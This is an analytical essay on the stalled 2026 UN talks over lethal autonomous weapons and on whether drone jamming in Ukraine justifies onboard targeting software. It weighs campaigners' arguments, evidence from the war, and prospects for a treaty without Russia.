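Nearly 130 countries agreed to the definition of lethal autonomous weapons in the CCW expert group's September text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). More than 70 states saw the group's work as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the coalition's monitoring project.

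HRW had urged diplomats in its January *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) not to treat the draft as "an end in itself". At the group's last session, Docherty welcomed the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations in HRW's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

The campaigners' proposed ban on weapons that target people had made less progress. Stop Killer Robots (2025) had welcomed a draft paragraph restricting use to objects that are military by nature, but wanted explicit rules on anti-personnel weapons. In August the following year, the group was still asking states to take up the ban during negotiations, along with other issues the experts were not discussing (Stop Killer Robots 2026). Much of what would make case 5 illegal was therefore still a campaign demand.

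Support was wider at the UN General Assembly, where 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in October, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Voting for a resolution does not commit a state to a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument at the CCW Review Conference of 16 to 21 November. It had counted 120 or more in 2025, but that count was not limited to one conference, so the two figures do not show a fall in support.

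Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the conference for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". A clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Bot Mutiny reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish within one year.

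The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, whose Geneva address the coalition has used as its own, so he is not a neutral observer. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".

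On Friday diplomats tried a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the text was still a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

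For a drone that has lost its link, deleting the reference to prohibitions and restrictions may matter more than changing the verb. The campaigners would use prohibitions to ban case 5 and restrictions to regulate case 4, and the mandate now guarantees neither. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that he still expects the drafting to establish which weapons can be forbidden and which can be regulated (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Verity Coyle of HRW called the outcome "disappointing".

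In 2020 Docherty thought a strong treaty would probably mean leaving the CCW. She suggested the General Assembly, where states adopted the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, or an independent process like those that produced the landmine and cluster munition bans. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots considered the forum less important than getting started. Outside the CCW, states could define last-stage guidance and set a time limit after a lost link without Russian or American consent, but neither country would have to join the treaty.

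## The jamming argument from Ukraine and the campaign's answer

If willing states wrote a treaty outside the CCW and Ukraine joined it, Ukraine would have to follow rules that did not bind the army jamming its drones. Supporters of autonomy see this as a reason to reject a ban. Their argument has four premises:

1. Jamming stops many remotely piloted drones before they reach their targets.
2. A defender who is short of soldiers loses lives and ground when its drones fail.
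3. Onboard software restores much of the lost effect, because the drone no longer needs its operator at the end of the flight.
4. A ban would therefore hurt a defender who obeyed it and help an attacker who jams or cheats.

Evidence from the war supports the first three premises fairly well. Whether the fourth holds depends on what the ban covers, since software can get around jamming either by following a tank that an operator picked or by searching on its own for soldiers to attack.

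### What the software restores

The main figures come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. About 10–20 per cent of drone attacks succeed without autonomous navigation, which here includes last-stage guidance, compared with about 70–80 per cent with it. A crew therefore needs five to ten drones on average for one success without it, and fewer than one and a half with it. This roughly fits the study's other estimate, that one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine.

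These figures don't come from a controlled trial. CSIS interviewed Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, but does not say in its summary who counted the attacks or how heavy the jamming was. The manufacturers also have a financial interest in favorable figures. Some of the gain comes from the software compensating for unskilled pilots rather than for jamming. "Success" is also loosely defined, since Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", not on a particular point of the target. That may be accurate enough for attacking a truck in a field, but not one parked beside a house.

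Still, the software would be valuable even if it only doubled the success rate, since a crew would then need half as many drones. Ukraine is also very short of people. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* puts its frontline units at 50 to 60 per cent of authorised strength, and some at 30 per cent. The head of Ukraine's Defense Artificial Intelligence Center told the Associated Press that AI is "about our survival". Russia has the same incentive to automate, because both sides were deploying jammers that cut pilots off from their drones, as the Kyiv Post reported in 2024.

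### What is in use, and what Ukraine plans

In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, according to CSIS. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones that year, so this was about one in 200. The share has probably grown since, and the Associated Press reports that many newer systems can stay locked on a target despite jamming. But Ukrainian developers interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describe mostly tracking, target locking and guidance in the last stage of flight. They say both sides are capable of more autonomy than this but do not use it widely. The analyst Samuel Bendett told International Policy Digest that most systems still rely on human operators.

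CSIS found that the software can recognise targets from about a kilometre away on average in combat, and from up to two kilometres in good conditions. If the operator approves a target from a kilometre away and then loses the link, a drone flying at 100 km/h will strike about 36 seconds after the approval.

Some of the war's best-known robotic attacks involved little autonomy. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using dozens of ground robots and drones but no infantry. People steered the machines remotely throughout, so the attack needed working communications links.

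In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar gave one reason for keeping people involved. Recognition software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody died, but the Ukrainians who saw the mistake concluded that they could not delegate such decisions to a machine. Bondar said their motive was safety more than ethics. This is a single anecdote with no error rate, but it is relevant to weapons that lose their communications link, because nobody could correct a jammed drone that made the same mistake while searching for soldiers.

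In June 2026 a report surfaced that Ukrainian forces had tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, and that the drones had killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed and says this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. But there may have been an earlier case. AOL's *Threat of 'killer robots' in Ukraine increasingly realistic, warns expert* cites a UN report that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone may have attacked retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, though the manufacturer says the drone cannot do this.

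The campaigners' account of whether autonomous weapons are in use has changed. Stop Killer Robots wrote in its undated *Frequently asked questions*, some time after November 2023, that there were no verified reports of weapons choosing and attacking targets without human approval. By August 2026, it was telling diplomats in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* that armies were now deploying autonomous weapons, "for example in Ukraine". Human Rights Watch was more careful a month later and referred to "growing reports" of deployment.

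Ukraine has no law that defines an autonomous weapon. The closest thing to an official position is a government white paper without legal force, which Bondar described to GZERO Media. The government wants to comply with international law and to avoid limiting military AI. She thought these aims were hard to reconcile, since there are no international rules on the subject yet and nobody inside Ukraine will stop developers in the meantime.

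Mykhailo Fedorov, now the defence minister, called fully autonomous weapons a "logical and inevitable next step", AOL reported in 2024. The Cipher Brief describes full drone autonomy as the ultimate objective. The officials who spoke to CSIS described a more limited goal, in which machines would do as much as possible but people would still decide whether to attack.

### What the campaigners have replied

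Neither HRW nor Stop Killer Robots appears to have published a direct reply to the claim that jamming in Ukraine makes autonomy necessary. They have answered the general argument about communications and commented on Ukraine, but separately.

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* lists the ability to operate "without a line of communication after deployment" among the claimed military advantages of fully autonomous weapons. It names substitutes that could provide several of the other advantages. Semi-autonomous weapons could also be precise and keep soldiers out of danger, and automatic defences could react to missiles just as well. It names no substitute for operating without a link, and its only direct reply on that point is one sentence warning that the weapons "could make poor, independent choices" with no possibility of a human override.

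The warning is sound for a drone that looks for its own targets, but an army whose drones keep failing needs an alternative. HRW gave part of an answer on the same page, where it noted that semi-autonomous weapons can track targets with comparable technology while a person decides whether to fire. It made this point about precision, though, and did not apply it to jamming.

Stop Killer Robots' *Military and killer robots*, an undated web page, lists operating with "insecure communications" among the benefits that supporters claim. The coalition answers all the claimed benefits together. It says that people once made similar arguments for landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and that autonomous weapons would endanger soldiers and civilians by reacting to their surroundings in unexpected ways. It concludes that the dangers far outweigh the advantages, but it doesn't address communications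 specifically. A country under invasion may weigh the dangers differently.

The coalition also believes that no commander would want to hand control to an autonomous weapon. The evidence from Ukraine is mixed. The soldiers in Bondar's story wanted to keep the final decision, but Fedorov's ministry seems willing to give up a good deal of control if the technology improves.

Peter Asaro, a spokesperson for Stop Killer Robots, addressed Ukraine's position more directly in 2024, telling AOL that in a war that threatens a country's independence, "you become desperate for anything you can get your hands on". He meant to explain why states push boundaries, not to excuse them. He hoped that governments would ban autonomous weapons before any army relied on them too heavily, as they had banned chemical weapons after the First World War.

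HRW has come closer to a standard that could apply to a jammed drone, although it was not discussing Ukraine. At a CCW consultation in May 2025, Bonnie Docherty, speaking for Human Rights Watch (2025), said that absolute human control was not required, but that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", and that limits become less effective the earlier they are set. An operator who marks a tank 36 seconds before impact could plausibly meet this standard, but a commander who sends a drone on a 20-minute search would have more trouble.

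In September 2026 Docherty asked states to keep a passage of the UN draft that listed components of human control. Human Rights Watch wanted to retain limits on the number of engagements and the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon. A drone that nobody can reach fails the second requirement on a strict reading, though a timer that makes the drone abort might be enough on a looser one. Docherty did not say which reading Human Rights Watch intended, and the answer could determine whether a jammed drone may search at all.

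### The reply that the treaty policy allows

The campaigners' policy contains a better answer to the jamming argument than any of these replies. In its *Frequently asked questions*, Stop Killer Robots discusses gun sights that lock on to a target chosen by a person and fire at that person's command. It does not count them as autonomous weapons, because a human decides to attack. The same reasoning would leave most of the software now in use in Ukraine outside the treaty. The comparison isn't perfect, because a bullet leaves the gun at once while a drone may go on steering for half a minute. The coalition does not present this reasoning as a reply to the jamming argument.

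The campaign's answer works much better for vehicles than for soldiers, because the coalition's 2025 brief suggests a ban on drones that follow a marked soldier. If that is the policy, Ukraine could use last-stage guidance against a Russian truck but not against the infantry who climb out of it. Jamming protects the infantry just as well as the truck, so the jamming argument would apply in full to the proposed ban.

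The campaigners could still raise their moral objection, but it has little force once a person has looked at the soldier on the screen and decided to attack. The objection is to "digital dehumanisation", the reduction of people to data points, a concern of HRW's that UN News (2025) reported in an article on Ukraine's reliance on drones.

### Human pilots in Kherson

A human operator with a good link can also commit war crimes. Human Rights Watch (2025) investigated several hundred Russian drone attacks on civilians and civilian objects in Kherson, Ukraine, since June 2024. Operators up to 25 km away watched live video and controlled the drones with what HRW called "deadly precision". Supporters of autonomy could reasonably question whether human control protected civilians in Kherson.

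Human Rights Watch addressed a version of this in 2016, when it wrote that the problems with armed drones came more from how people used them than from the technology. That point is fair but limited. Meaningful human control is a minimum condition for a lawful attack, and Human Rights Watch does not claim that it guarantees one.

Drone attacks on civilians in Kherson also complicate the case for defeating jammers. When jamming cuts the video feed, a pilot hunting civilians loses sight of them, but a drone with last-stage guidance could still finish the attack. Attackers can use this guidance as well as defenders, so civilians under attack may be safer when jamming works.

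### Wired drones and better links

In 2024, Russia introduced drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, and Ukraine quickly adopted them, Bendett told International Policy Digest. The cable carries the pictures and commands, so radio jamming cannot cut the link, and a person can call off the attack until the last moment. Both armies also use drones to relay signals. These methods are substitutes for autonomy, but the campaigners' replies do not mention them.

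Cables and relay drones don't replace autonomy everywhere. A drone has to carry its cable and unwind it in flight, which reduces its range and payload, and the cable can snag or break. A relay drone can be jammed or shot down. Each wired drone also still needs its own pilot, which doesn't help an army that is running out of people.

Ukraine's strikes on oil refineries hundreds of kilometres inside Russia are far beyond the reach of a cable, but they pose only a limited problem for the campaigners, because a refinery does not move and the proposed treaty would not cover a drone that flies to a fixed point. However, Kyiv Post reported that some of these attacks use AI to spot targets or threats along the way, with human oversight, and the treaty might cover that use.

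### Whether necessity excuses a breach

Military necessity does not excuse breaking a rule of war unless the rule itself allows for it, because the states that wrote the rules took military need into account. An American tribunal at Nuremberg applied this principle in 1948 to German generals who pleaded necessity for crimes in the Balkans. The International Court of Justice came closest to an exception in 1996, when it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons if its survival was at stake.

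Jamming therefore gives Ukraine no excuse for launching a drone that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. But states have not yet agreed on a treaty about autonomous weapons, and they can properly weigh military need while they write one, so the jamming argument is much stronger as advice to the drafters than as a defence in court.

Human Rights Watch has mostly treated military need for autonomous weapons as a warning sign. In 2016 it predicted that armies with regulated autonomous weapons would be tempted to misuse them "in dire circumstances". It also argued that an arms race would push states to field untested weapons for an advantage that would disappear once the technology spread. Both predictions are plausible for Ukraine, but a country that fears losing the war this year may settle for a temporary advantage, particularly if its enemy is developing the same weapons.

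### From following a target to choosing one

Last-stage guidance could easily lead to drones that choose their own targets. CSIS describes software that comes in small modules, fits many kinds of drone and can be updated quickly. Software that helps an operator recognise a tank already has much of the capability needed to find one. An army that has bought thousands of these modules needs less new equipment to start using drones that choose their own targets.

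How soon armies adopt drones that choose their own targets depends partly on where the jamming begins. If the link fails in the last kilometre, the operator has probably already seen and marked the target, so the drone doesn't have to choose one. If jamming also covers the approach, the operator may never see a target. In that case last-stage guidance is useless, and the army has to use a drone controlled by cable, send one to a fixed target, or let one search by itself. This is the strongest argument for allowing searches within limits, and the campaigners have not answered it.

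The shortage of soldiers may create more pressure for full autonomy than jamming does. Last-stage guidance still requires a person to choose each target. Fedorov wants to remove drone operators from the battlefield, and the near-term plan described in The Cipher Brief is to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country. That plan relies on long communications links, so it is still vulnerable to jamming. Full autonomy would reduce the need for operators as well as for links, so the pressure for it would remain even if engineers built a radio that nobody could jam.

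None of this makes the next step inevitable. The misidentified soldier made Ukrainians more cautious, and recognising an enemy soldier is harder than following a vehicle that someone has already marked. The risk of moving to that step is a good reason to write a clear rule about who chooses the target, but a weaker reason to ban last-stage guidance, because a ban would take away a useful weapon over what a later version might do.

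### A treaty without Russia

Russia could refuse to join the treaty. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots argued that states that still value international law should go ahead without the others. It pointed to a procedure in the CCW that lets a majority of the parties, 65 or more, call a negotiating conference. According to Human Rights Watch, 70 parties supported moving to negotiations by September. Not all of them would necessarily back this route.

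Encryption would make cheating even harder to prove. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt their onboard software so that Russia cannot copy it. The same encryption would keep an investigator from reading the settings of a captured drone, and Russian companies can encrypt their software too.

The campaigners expect a treaty to influence states outside it. Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that many of them would follow a ban because of the stigma, and the coalition says in its *Frequently asked questions* that clear rules would shape how the technology develops. Restrictions by supplier countries might also affect an army whose government had not signed the treaty. According to CSIS, Chinese export controls on drone parts have already affected what Ukraine builds. But most of the parts are hard to restrict because they have civilian uses.

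Stigma has done little to restrain Russia so far. Russia never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and Human Rights Watch found that its drones carried antipersonnel mines, among other weapons, in Kherson. Ukraine had joined, so it was bound by a ban that its invader ignored, as the fourth premise predicts. In 2025 Ukraine's president signed a decree to leave the treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, also withdrew.

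This is the most serious evidence against the campaigners' reliance on stigma, and it comes from a treaty they regard as a model. States under threat may abandon a ban if they think it weakens their defence too much. A treaty that let Ukraine keep last-stage guidance would weaken its defence far less than one that banned the software, so Ukraine would have less reason to leave.
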